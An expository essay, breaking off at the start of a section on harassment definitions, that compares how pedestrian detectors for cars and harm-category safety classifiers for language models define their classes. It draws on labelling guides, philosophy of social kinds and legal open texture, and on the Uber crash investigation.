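# How class definitions in machine perception compare with harm categories for language-model classifiers

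## What a class definition does in a pedestrian detector and in a safety classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. Carmakers use detectors to find and name objects in data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), so that a car can tell a pedestrian from a parked van. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use safety classifiers to identify messages in harm categories such as harassment, hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Both kinds of program need a class definition, which is a written or implied statement of what belongs to the class. Someone has to decide whether a man in a wheelchair is a pedestrian and whether a cruel joke is harassment. If no written definition covers these cases, the people who label the training examples decide them one at a time.

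### Learning a class from examples

Engineers usually train a model to recognise pedestrians or hate speech from examples rather than programming a rule. They gather the examples, have people label each one, and adjust the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Then they test the model on labelled examples that weren't used in training. The labels treated as correct in both steps are called the ground truth, though they are only what the labellers put down, sometimes with the help of a labelling guide.

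In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) explain that a car's pedestrian detector learns what a pedestrian is only from the pictures in its training set, so it will mistake people on the road for something else if they lack the features that the pictured pedestrians shared. Most of the commonly used datasets had no wheelchairs. When Barzamini and colleagues added pictures of pedestrians in wheelchairs and retrained a detector, it detected pedestrians more accurately.

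Text classifiers learn in much the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method: people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy that already exists in writing, and the model trains on the examples alone. It never sees the policy. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples share and how they differ from the safe ones. (OpenAI published the piece to announce a model that works differently and receives the policy text each time it classifies something.)

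A trained model usually produces a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. A false positive is a yes for something outside the class. A false negative is a no for something inside it. Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, define the two ratios that engineers most often quote, where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives:

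- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's positives that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the class that the model finds.

If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector marks 95 things as pedestrians, 90 of them correctly, its recall is 0.90 and its precision is about 0.95.

These figures all measure agreement with the ground truth, so they depend on the class definition, including any gaps in it. If the labellers left out everyone in a wheelchair, a detector's score doesn't drop when it misses these people, and each one it detects counts as a false positive.

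### From a score to a braking car or a blocked message

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents every step of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a trained detector, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If it detects a pedestrian, another model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check for impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence is above a threshold, the car brakes at full power.

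A missed pedestrian may well die, although the driver still has a chance to brake. "Ghost braking", where the car stops hard for an animal or a traffic cone, can also kill, and Borg and colleagues judge that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. They therefore allow the component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. They count false positives per image because a photograph contains no fixed list of non-pedestrians, so object detection has no true negatives. True negatives can be counted for a text classifier because messages arrive as separate items.

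When a safety classifier flags a message, its operator has more options than a car does when it detects a pedestrian. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a service that returns an overall flag, a list of categories and a score for each category. The developer decides how to use these results, though the guide suggests using the flag for a first decision and the categories and scores for logging, audit trails or human review queues. In a sample configuration from NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a chatbot refuses to respond to any message that the service flags or that has a violence score above 0.5.

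OpenAI chains classifiers in its own products. For biology and self-harm, small, fast models with high recall flag anything near the subject, and a slower reasoning model reviews what they flag. For image and video generation, the reasoning model blocks unsafe output in real time. In other settings it runs in the background, so that the user does not have to wait and the company can still step in. A pedestrian detector in a car four seconds from a collision cannot pass the case to a slower reviewer. Text classifiers, however, produce a kind of false positive that is unfamiliar in pedestrian detection. The OpenAI guide warns that a chatbot's refusal can itself trigger a flag, presumably because the refusal mentions the thing refused.

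A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 illustrates how much an object's class can affect a system's response to it. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation reconstructed how the system had tracked her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the class switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle". The forecast of her path depended on the class. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. Each time the class changed, the system also ignored her previous positions. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking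 for another second, a delay Uber had built in because of concern about false alarms.

The wrong label was one of several factors in the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the failure of the human operator, distracted by her phone, to monitor the road and the system, and lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. One of Uber's later fixes was to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, which makes the forecast depend less on the correct label without requiring a better definition of "pedestrian".

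### Why engineers want a specification, and why "pedestrian" resists one

A specification states what a component must do across all the inputs it may meet, in terms that let someone else check whether it does. Car safety relies heavily on specifications, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and software, engineers derive safety requirements from a hazard, refine them down to each piece of software, and verify every step against the one above. The resulting documented argument is called the safety case. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods no longer apply, even for a model whose inner workings people can read. Their estimate weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends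 it.

Salay and Czarnecki think a training set cannot replace a specification, because a training set is finite and may not represent the conditions on the road, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many cases. A model trained to agree with a set of examples will also largely agree with them whether or not the examples are right, so that agreement is not evidence that they are. Labels can also be inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

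Written requirements for pedestrian detectors look exact except for the word "pedestrian". SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Under a sample requirement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a component 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians "on or close to the crossing" in their correct position. A tester can measure 50 metres but needs a definition of "pedestrian", which in SMIRK's case came from the simulator. Borg and colleagues took the human figures in its object catalogue: men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans, and male road workers. They also restricted the system to upright poses, so a person sitting or lying on the road is outside its scope.

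That answer is workable for a demonstrator, but less so for real roads. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from car companies, their suppliers and research institutes about the requirements they give to labellers. One of the vague definitions that came up was whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. In SMIRK, construction workers counted as pedestrians because the catalogue happened to include some.

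Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, uses the pedestrian as her example of "hard-to-specify concepts". Barzamini and colleagues define a concept as hard to specify when its instances differ so much that it has no clear, agreed definition, even though people recognise the instances by intuition. They ask whether a person riding, carrying or standing on a bike is a pedestrian. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, class pedestrians among "socially-constructed concepts" that have no agreed definition.

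Logical conditions can partly define the class "pedestrian". An image that meets a sufficient condition S shows a pedestrian, and every image that shows a pedestrian meets a necessary condition N. For S, Salay and Czarnecki propose an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. Anything that fits is very probably a pedestrian, but the condition leaves out a wheelchair user, a person with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a lamp post. For N they propose being less than 8 feet tall, which rules out very little. A great many objects satisfy N but not S, and the two conditions don't settle whether these are pedestrians. The definition also relies on concepts such as "leg", "arm" and "torso", which nobody can fully specify in terms of pixels either, a difficulty they call the grounding problem.

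Their remedy is a partial specification, which constrains the answers without fixing all of them. One useful constraint is an invariant, a change to the input that should not change the answer. For example, a detector should still recognize a pedestrian when she is moved to another part of the image. Hu and colleagues extend this idea by using human eyesight to decide which changes a detector must withstand. When they added noise too faint for a person to see, the detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had not reported before. Such a test can reveal errors without defining any of the classes, but a detector passes it if it gives the same wrong answer before and after the change.

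A car doesn't always need to know an object's class. Salay and Czarnecki point out that for avoiding obstacles it may be enough to tell objects from empty space, a task that engineers might be able to specify completely. Knowing that an object is a pedestrian still helps the car plan its next few seconds, because a pedestrian's movements are hard to predict and call for more caution.

In a 2025 survey of the field, Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe "pedestrian" as "an inherently unspecifiable concept". They regard partial specification, backed by monitoring while the system runs, as the practical way forward, but concede that nobody has a good account of how much partial specification is enough. Later that year, in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) showed what a full chain of requirements might look like for a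 system that keeps a car in its lane. They began with a limit on the chance of leaving the safe area, less than one in a hundred million per hour, and worked down to a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995 for the model that detects lane markings. To keep road debris out of the class, they used a threshold of 30 centimetres, the minimum length of a standard broken-line marking. Engineers have no comparable standard to draw on when defining "pedestrian".

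Harm categories, by contrast, normally start from a written policy that a platform or AI company has before anyone labels a message. The policy resembles a specification, but it uses words like "harassment" and "hateful", and a tester has to know what those words cover to check a classifier against it.

### Two cases without an obvious label

A person stands astride a bicycle at a traffic light, with both feet on the ground. She has the legs, arms and standing posture in Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian. But she will probably ride off along the traffic lane when the light turns green, so a definition based on posture and one based on expected movement give her different labels.

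Suppose someone writes that a man on the bus shouted a slur at a schoolboy, quotes the slur, and says that it was vile. The message contains a word common in hate speech, and some readers may find that word painful in any setting, but the writer quotes it to condemn it. A policy that simply prohibits slurs does not specify whether it covers every use of the word or only its use as an attack.

People who build detectors or write content policies have to get thousands of such cases labelled, check the labels, and decide which mistakes they would rather make. The question is which methods and lessons from one kind of class also apply to the other.

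## Physical kinds and categories made by social rules

People who agree on where the woman astride her bicycle has her feet and how fast she is moving can still disagree about whether she is a pedestrian. Similarly, readers who agree on every word of the message with the quoted slur can disagree about whether it is hate speech. Closer observation won't settle either disagreement, because both are about how the class is defined. Philosophers have long argued over how much a class depends on the things in it and how much on the people who defined it. Their distinctions bear on whether engineers can specify and test a harm category the way they specify and test a class of road user.

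### Natural kinds, social kinds and roles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Chemical elements are the usual example. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom has a number in between, so people didn't have to decide where to draw the line between the two elements. By contrast, the grouping "culinary vegetables" reflects what cooks care about, though it isn't arbitrary.

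Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives a rough test for whether a fact depends on people, which is to ask whether it could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The gravitational pull between the earth and the moon passes this test, but a twenty-dollar bill does not, because nothing in the chemistry of the paper makes it money. People have to accept that it counts as money, and Searle writes the general rule as "X counts as Y in context C". In his parable, a community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall decays until only a line of stones is left. If people go on treating the line as a boundary that they must not cross, it still works as a barrier, but only because they accept it.

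Money, marriages and governments are social kinds, which depend on what people think or do. But *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) counts recession and racism among the social kinds that can exist without anyone having beliefs about them. A country could be in recession before any economist had the concept.

A role is narrower. In Basic Formal Ontology, a vocabulary that researchers use to organise scientific data, a thing has a *role* because of circumstances it need not be in, and it can lose the role without changing physically. Students and priests have roles, and so does a stone that marks a property line. "Pedestrian" looks like a role too, because a cyclist who gets off and walks becomes a pedestrian without any change to her body. The labelling company Scale has a rule for this case in its *Private Docs Introduction*, a menu of classes for driving data whose latest dated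 change is from 2021. Labellers end the "cyclist" track in one frame and start a "pedestrian with object" track in the next.

Some classes of people change because someone has classified them. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect, and his first example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and unhappy people began to show the symptoms that doctors expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and a large number became part of the standard description, so therapists looked for more. Hacking stresses that clinics, talk shows, training weekends and a popular theory about childhood abuse helped cause this, along with the name itself.

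Hacking also denies that natural kinds form a clear class, or even a vague but useful one, though he grants that some classifications are more natural than others. That difference in degree is enough for comparing detectors with safety classifiers.

### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Even a careful definition leaves gaps. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in 1945. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after dying. Nothing English speakers have said or done determines whether such an animal would still be a cat.

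Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and we can sharpen it by agreeing that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture this way because nobody knows in advance where the gaps will appear. "Mother" seemed to have no gap until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Once such a case turns up, speakers can rule on it, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother", but some gaps will remain whichever they choose.

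The best-known example in law comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who later borrowed Waismann's phrase. A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the facts don't determine, and take responsibility for its consequences.

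Hart warned against picking out a few features of a standard vehicle (it runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power) and treating them as the definition in every legal rule. A judge who did this would count an electric toy car as a vehicle but not a bicycle, whatever the purpose of the park rule. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian, which includes two legs and a standing posture, would cause the same problem if an engineer mistook it for a full definition.

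Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the plain cases in Hart's core depend on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes his example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought we couldn't tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

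### An argument against transfer

These distinctions suggest a quick argument that perception has little to teach the people who write content policies:

1. Physical facts settle whether something is a pedestrian.
2. Whether a message is hateful depends partly on a community's norms.
3. Methods of specification work only where facts settle membership.
4. So perception's methods do not transfer to harm categories.

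Each of the argument's three premises is weaker than it looks. The argument still has some appeal, because most of us would rather be asked to count pedestrians than hateful remarks.

### Whether physical facts settle who is a pedestrian

American states define pedestrians differently. Under section 467 of the California Vehicle Code, a pedestrian is a person on foot or using any human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle, such as roller skates, a skateboard or a kick scooter. The section also includes people in motorised wheelchairs if a disability prevents them from getting about otherwise. Under section 130 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, a pedestrian is any person afoot or in a wheelchair. That definition omits skates and scooters, and elsewhere the same law gives an in-line skater on the roadway the rights and duties of a driver. Neither state counts the rider of an electric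 scooter as a pedestrian.

Scale's menu for lidar data classifies pedestrians differently again. Its "wheeled pedestrian" class is for people on skates, skateboards and unpowered scooters. Its "pedestrian with object" class covers people in wheelchairs, people pushing bicycles, and people on scooters or skateboards. A skateboarder therefore fits both classes, even though the menu's instructions are to keep them separate.

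The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* distinguishes the membership condition of a social category from whatever set up that condition. The first premise conflates the two. A legislature set up the condition in New York, and it could add skaters next year. But once the condition is in place, a witness can usually check whether a person meets it by looking at their feet. The premise is therefore false as written but nearly true in a weaker form: physical facts settle most cases after somebody has stipulated the boundary. Even the weaker form has exceptions, since no camera can establish that the driver of a motorised wheelchair in California has no other way of getting about.

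The two states probably differ because their definitions serve rules about right of way, and each legislature decided for itself how to classify skaters. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate how categories depend on purpose with tomatoes, which belong with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in a biology class. A detector has a different purpose from a traffic law. A car has to avoid the skater in both states, and her speed relative to a walker matters more for predicting her path than her legal category does.

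### Whether harm depends on a community's norms

The second premise is about hateful messages, but the conclusion is about harm categories in general, and some of those depend heavily on technical fact. For example, a community's opinion doesn't change whether a set of instructions would produce a toxic agent, so chemists in different countries who judged the instructions would be answering the same question.

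Norms and purposes still affect the boundaries of physical categories. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as industry or medicine, if their types and quantities suit those purposes. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon therefore depends on more than its chemical structure. Searle holds that functions in general depend on more than physical facts, since a thing has a purpose only relative to somebody who values the result. A policy writer also has to choose how much detail makes a text "instructions", and whether to flag a recipe that its author believed in but that would fail. Whether the recipe works is a matter of fact, although few labellers could tell and nobody should test it.

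Hate speech fits the premise better. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Meta's policy on hateful conduct, as reworded in January 2025, covers direct attacks on people based on any of ten characteristics, which include disability, caste, serious illness and sexual orientation as well as race and religion. It does not cover attacks on concepts or institutions.

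A post can easily meet one definition but not the other. Comparing disabled people to vermin is an attack under Meta's policy, but disability isn't one of the treaty's three grounds. A slur aimed at one person for his religion breaks Meta's rule even if it doesn't urge anyone to act, whereas the treaty requires incitement. A call to burn down a minority's homes because of its faith falls under both. Much of the difference comes from their purposes. Meta uses its policy to decide which posts to take down, while states use the treaty to decide what to make illegal, so a broad definition in the treaty could put people in prison for being offensive.

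As with the skater, two authorities with different purposes drew different boundaries. The classes differ in how a labeller applies their definitions. She can apply New York's definition of a pedestrian by looking for feet or a wheelchair. To apply Meta's harm definition, she has to judge whether a word is a slur or a comparison is dehumanising, and both judgements depend on how people have used such language against a group. Social norms therefore help to set Meta's definition and also affect how it is applied.

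Incitement under the treaty also depends on facts outside the text. The Rabat Plan of Action, adopted in 2012 by experts convened by the UN human rights office, lists six factors for judging whether speech is serious enough to be a crime: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form, how far the speech spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. The same sentence could meet this threshold if a militia leader broadcast it during a civil war but not if a teenager posted it to a few followers.

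I think norms are facts too, since a linguist can find out which words the speakers of a dialect treat as slurs, and can be wrong about it. But these facts only help if the category is meant to track what a community regards as hateful. Khalidi's treatment of racism suggests another possibility. If racism can exist where nobody has any beliefs about it, then a whole community might see nothing wrong with a racist remark and be mistaken. A policy writer who wants to flag what is hateful, whether or not the speaker's community recognises it, can't settle the question by surveying that community.

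### Six classes from physical to social

Both fields mix physical kinds with categories made by social rules, so ranking individual classes is more useful than ranking whole fields. The order below runs from the class that depends most on physical fact to the one that depends most on social rules and judgments. One harm category comes before two of the driving classes.

1. Human body. Anatomy settles nearly every case, and no legislature can change the answer for a particular object on the road. Waismann's gaps remain possible, but a labelling team could work for years without meeting one.
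2. Working weapon instructions. Chemistry or physics settles whether the instructions work. The class comes after "human body" because "weapon" brings in a purpose and "instructions" needs a stipulated level of detail.
3. Pedestrian. The evidence is mostly visible, but the boundary is a stipulation that differs between states. A vote can move thousands of skaters across it overnight, which is why it comes after a class whose main test is chemical.
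4. Construction worker. Scale defines the class by a person's "main purpose", and a photograph doesn't contain a purpose. Labellers have to rely on helmets and bright vests, which are what Searle calls status indicators, like a police uniform or a wedding ring. A surveyor may wear the same vest. And someone in that vest who is directing traffic at roadworks belongs under "police officer" on Scale's menu, which includes traffic flaggers.
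5. Harassment. "I know where you live" may be a joke between friends or a threat from a stranger. Whether the recipient knows the sender, or has asked him to stop, is a plain fact, though usually one outside the message. How much unwanted contact is too much is a social judgment.
6. Hate speech. Someone has to choose the list of protected groups, and the force of a word depends on its history among speakers. The class is also open to something like Hacking's looping effect. When members of a group take up a slur as a name for themselves, partly in response to its use against them, the word no longer works as an attack in every mouth.

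The last two places in the ranking are the least certain. A harassment policy based on what a reasonable person would find distressing may require more social judgment than a hate speech policy that is mainly a list of banned comparisons. A policy's wording can therefore move a category along the scale, just as a statute that defines a pedestrian as a person on foot can make that category easier to judge by sight.

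### Specifying a boundary that somebody drew

The third premise, that specification works only where facts settle membership, can be read in two ways. If "facts" means physical facts independent of people, the premise is false. Searle distinguishes how a thing exists from how we can know about it. Money exists only because people accept it, yet anyone who denies that a genuine twenty-dollar bill is money is mistaken. Engineers can specify a machine that accepts banknotes, test it on real and forged ones, and count its errors. The 30-centimetre threshold in Shahbeigi and colleagues' requirements for lane markings was also a human convention.

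If "facts" includes social facts and stipulations, the premise is more plausible, but it no longer excludes harm categories as such. The question is then whether someone can write the stipulation clearly enough for different people to apply it the same way. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this question with rules for language models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They illustrate the difficulty with the instruction to minimise harm, which one reader may take to cover only physical injury and another to cover hurt feelings or a damaged reputation.

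He and colleagues tried two remedies from law. They revised ambiguous rules, as a government agency does when it turns a broad statute into detailed regulations, and they gave the models that applied the rules explicit instructions on how to interpret them, as courts do with their canons of interpretation. They then had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both remedies significantly reduced the entropy of the panel's answers, which measures how spread out the answers are and is zero when they are all the same. This suggests that value-laden rules can be specified more precisely, but it doesn't show that the models converged on a good reading, since a panel can agree on a bad one.

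A clear rule can still fit its purpose poorly, as Hart's toy car shows, and a poor fit has different consequences in the two fields. If a labelling guide puts skaters in an odd class, it matters little as long as the car avoids them, and hardly anyone contests being a "wheeled pedestrian" in a training set. A hate speech policy could reach near-perfect agreement by listing forbidden words, but it would then flag the man who reported the abuse of a schoolboy on the bus and miss a politely worded call to drive a minority out of town. The classification itself deprives these people of their post or their protection, which gives them reason to contest the boundary.

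Perception engineers never had the settled class membership that the premise requires. Salay and Czarnecki's invariants work without a complete definition of the class, so it doesn't follow that this method, at least, fails to transfer to harm categories.

Something like an invariant is easy to write for a hate speech classifier. The test replaces the religious group attacked in a message with another and checks that the label stays the same. Meta's policy protects both groups, so the test seems fair for a plain sentence such as "they are all vermin". It is less safe for a comparison that has a long history as an insult to one group and none as an insult to the other, where the label perhaps ought to change. An engineer who moves a pedestrian from the left of an image to the right has no such history to consider. To decide which swaps should leave the label unchanged, a policy team would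 need to know a good deal about how people insult each other.

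## The labelling guide as the working specification

A policy team's knowledge of insults, or an engineer's knowledge of cyclists, affects a classifier only after somebody turns it into labels. Most teams do this with a labelling guide. *Annotation Instructions*, a help page from Kognic, a Swedish company that labels driving data, describes an instruction as a specification of what to label and guidance on how to label it. For example, a customer might ask for cars and pedestrians, and add in a separate document that the box around each car should leave out the side mirrors. Guides for harm categories have similar parts: a definition, rulings on difficult cases and usually some worked examples.

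### How a ruling reaches the model

Suppose a team wants its detector to treat a cyclist who has stopped at a traffic light as a pedestrian. With the usual method, this takes four steps:

1. The author of the guide defines the class, perhaps as "a person on foot".
2. A labeller asks about a cyclist who has stopped and put a foot down. The author decides that she is a pedestrian and adds the ruling to the guide.
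3. Labellers work through thousands of images. When they come to a stopped cyclist, they remember the ruling, or look it up, and choose "pedestrian".
4. Engineers train the detector on the images and the labels.

Like the older moderation classifiers that OpenAI describes, the detector is trained on the labels without the guide, so it can easily learn a rule that differs from the guide's.

If the training set shows 10,000 people and 20 of them are stopped cyclists, a detector that breaks the ruling by classing all 20 as riders still agrees with 99.8% of the labels, so training will do little to correct it. If the labellers forget the ruling half the time, the detector trains on ten examples that follow it and ten that contradict it. Even if all 20 labels are correct, the detector could match them by relying on the traffic light in the background instead of the cyclist's foot, and nobody would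 notice until a cyclist stopped somewhere else.

A hate speech classifier can learn the wrong rule in the same way. If most of the harmless uses of slurs in its training set come from news articles, it may learn to treat journalistic style as a sign that a slur is harmless, and then flag the man's own account of the abuse on the bus.

A team that changes a ruling has to correct the old labels and retrain the model. This is one reason OpenAI now also offers models that take the policy as input at run time. But OpenAI reported in 2025 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

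Industry standards don't supply the missing definitions. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, developed OpenLABEL, a common file format for labels. Its concept paper specifies how a file records an object's type but mostly leaves the choice of type to the labeller, so one person may write "Person" where another writes "Pedestrian". A file can link to a shared dictionary of terms, but someone still has to write the entries.

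### One foot on the ground

Some guides barely define a pedestrian. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which describes a driving dataset, defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot, including by walking and running. Someone waiting at the kerb is doing neither, but few labellers would leave her out. They would have more trouble deciding how to label a cyclist who has stopped.

Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) work through this boundary one rule at a time in *Ambiguous Annotations*. Some of them work for Quality Match, a label-quality company. Many guides begin by defining anyone who walks or stands as a pedestrian and anyone who rides a bike or scooter as a rider. A man pushing his bicycle is then a pedestrian, but a woman sitting on her bicycle at a red light is neither walking nor, strictly speaking, standing. Because this situation is common, many guides add that anyone with at least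 one foot on the ground is a pedestrian.

Under that rule, the woman astride her bicycle with both feet down is a pedestrian, and a labeller can see this in a second without guessing what she will do next. But kick scooter riders push off with one foot every second or so, and the rule, applied literally, makes them pedestrians during each push and riders in between. In a system like Uber's in Tempe, those switches could spoil the forecast of the rider's path.

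*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) draws the line differently, defining a person as someone who would mainly rely on their legs to move. Someone standing next to a bicycle counts as a person if both legs are on the same side of it, so the woman astride hers is presumably a rider. People on horses and in convertibles are riders too, as are wheelchair users, whom Scale classes as pedestrians. Babies count as persons only by a special ruling, since they can't rely on their legs to move. An engineer who combines data labelled under the one-foot rule with Cityscapes data will train a detector on opposite labels for the same posture.

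A labeller can't apply the one-foot rule when the feet aren't visible, for example because a parked car hides them or the picture is too dark. Schwirten and colleagues show one photograph in which the foot on the ground is barely visible and another in which nobody could tell whether the left foot is down. The guide therefore needs another rule, and they suggest always choosing the same class when the labeller can't see both legs.

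A default label for cases where a leg is hidden requires further rules. Suppose the default is "rider", and a cyclist has one foot on the ground while the bicycle's frame hides her other leg. She is a pedestrian under the one-foot rule but a rider under the default, so the guide's author has to add which rule comes first. Someone also has to decide how dark a picture must be before a leg counts as hidden. The default also always errs in the same direction, because everyone who pushes a bicycle behind a row of parked cars is labelled a rider.

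Schwirten and colleagues conclude that no finite set of rules could cover every case. They also warn that lengthening the guide eventually causes errors, because labellers can no longer remember all of it.

### Why carmakers find labels hard to specify

For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people between December 2021 and April 2022. The interviewees worked at three international carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company, all active in the Swedish car industry. The researchers wanted to know why these companies struggled to tell each other what data and labels they needed.

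The companies did not agree on what made a label good. "Quality" could mean a tightly drawn box, the right class or the number of things labelled in each image. One interviewee said that even a company that set a quality requirement would not know how to check whether the labels met it. Customers often gave suppliers requirements that were too abstract to help, such as never missing a pedestrian. Whoever wrote the specification also had to guess which classes the company would want in future.

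Guides also lacked instructions for doubtful cases. One interviewee asked whether a labeller should guess or mark the object as unclear, and suggested that a wrong label might do more harm than marking it unclear. Such instructions matter more when labellers work under a time limit. Heyn and colleagues give the example of 20 seconds per image.

Another interviewee had seen hundreds of labellers interpret one specification differently, so that the same type of object got one class in one image and a different class in the next. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes that were a couple of pixels off. When Heyn and colleagues presented their findings to a workshop of 25 practitioners, pixel precision received none of the 31 votes on labelling problems. Consistency received the most, with five votes (16%), but several other problems received four each.

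Saeeda and colleagues heard similar complaints in their later interviews. One interviewee said it was contradictory to ask for a guide that is concise and also covers every detail. Another had found that trying to define edge cases only uncovered more exceptions. An expert at a labelling company argues in a companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand a guide. Length did not guarantee precision, and one project asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word. Labellers interpreted it differently, for example when deciding whether to include people on scooters.

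The companion paper also reports that labellers often don't know what the labels are for. Some had told an interviewee they could do better if they knew what the data was supposed to train. Both papers appear to draw on the same panel of 20 people, so they count as one body of evidence.

### A template for rulings

Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, designed a template to deal with these complaints. It begins with a "negotiation card", which the carmaker, its supplier and the labelling company use to agree on the purpose of the data, the classes and the checks before labelling starts. Each ruling then gets its own entry in a fixed form: when a certain thing appears in a certain setting, the annotator shall take a certain action. The entry also includes the reason for the ruling, a test of whether labellers have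 followed it, and an example picture.

There are three types of entry:

- Standard scenarios cover ordinary cases. In the worked example, a system for emergency braking in cities, a live person on foot is a pedestrian, even when pushing a bicycle. A person on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard is a rider.
- Edge-case scenarios cover rare or confusing cases that still belong in the data. A wheelchair user is a rider with an extra "wheelchair" label, because the car should expect a lower speed.
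- Exception scenarios cover data that labellers should set aside. If an image is too blurred to show an object's class, or if it shows a person on foot in the countryside, where the system isn't meant to operate, the labeller flags it for review.

The most useful thing to add to a rule in the labelling guide is probably the reason for it. For example, when a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, the labeller must draw the box around the whole estimated body, down to the feet, because the software that predicts the pedestrian's path needs the point where the feet touch the ground. A labeller who knows this can make a sensible attempt at a case the guide's author didn't anticipate.

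The reason for a definition doesn't always match its wording, however. The card separates pedestrians from riders because riders tend to move faster, which suggests that the woman astride her bicycle is a rider. But the card's definition of a pedestrian includes anyone standing on foot. Hart's park rule has the same problem. Under DARS, the labeller should flag the image, and the team can discuss it in a weekly call.

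The evidence for the template is so far mostly theoretical, as Peng and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real labelling project. They matched its parts against the 18 types of labelling error in the companion paper, which some of them co-wrote, and found that it addressed at least one cause of each. By their count, the card addresses 29 of 44 causes and the individual entries address 18, so agreeing on the task beforehand may matter more than how each ruling is worded. The template shortens each ruling but doesn't reduce the number of rulings, so a project with 140 pages of exceptions would still have a great many entries.

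### More than 300 lines on harassment

Published definitions of harm categories tend to be far shorter than 140 pages. OpenAI has defined harassment for its moderation service as "content that expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", so readers must already know what harassing language is.

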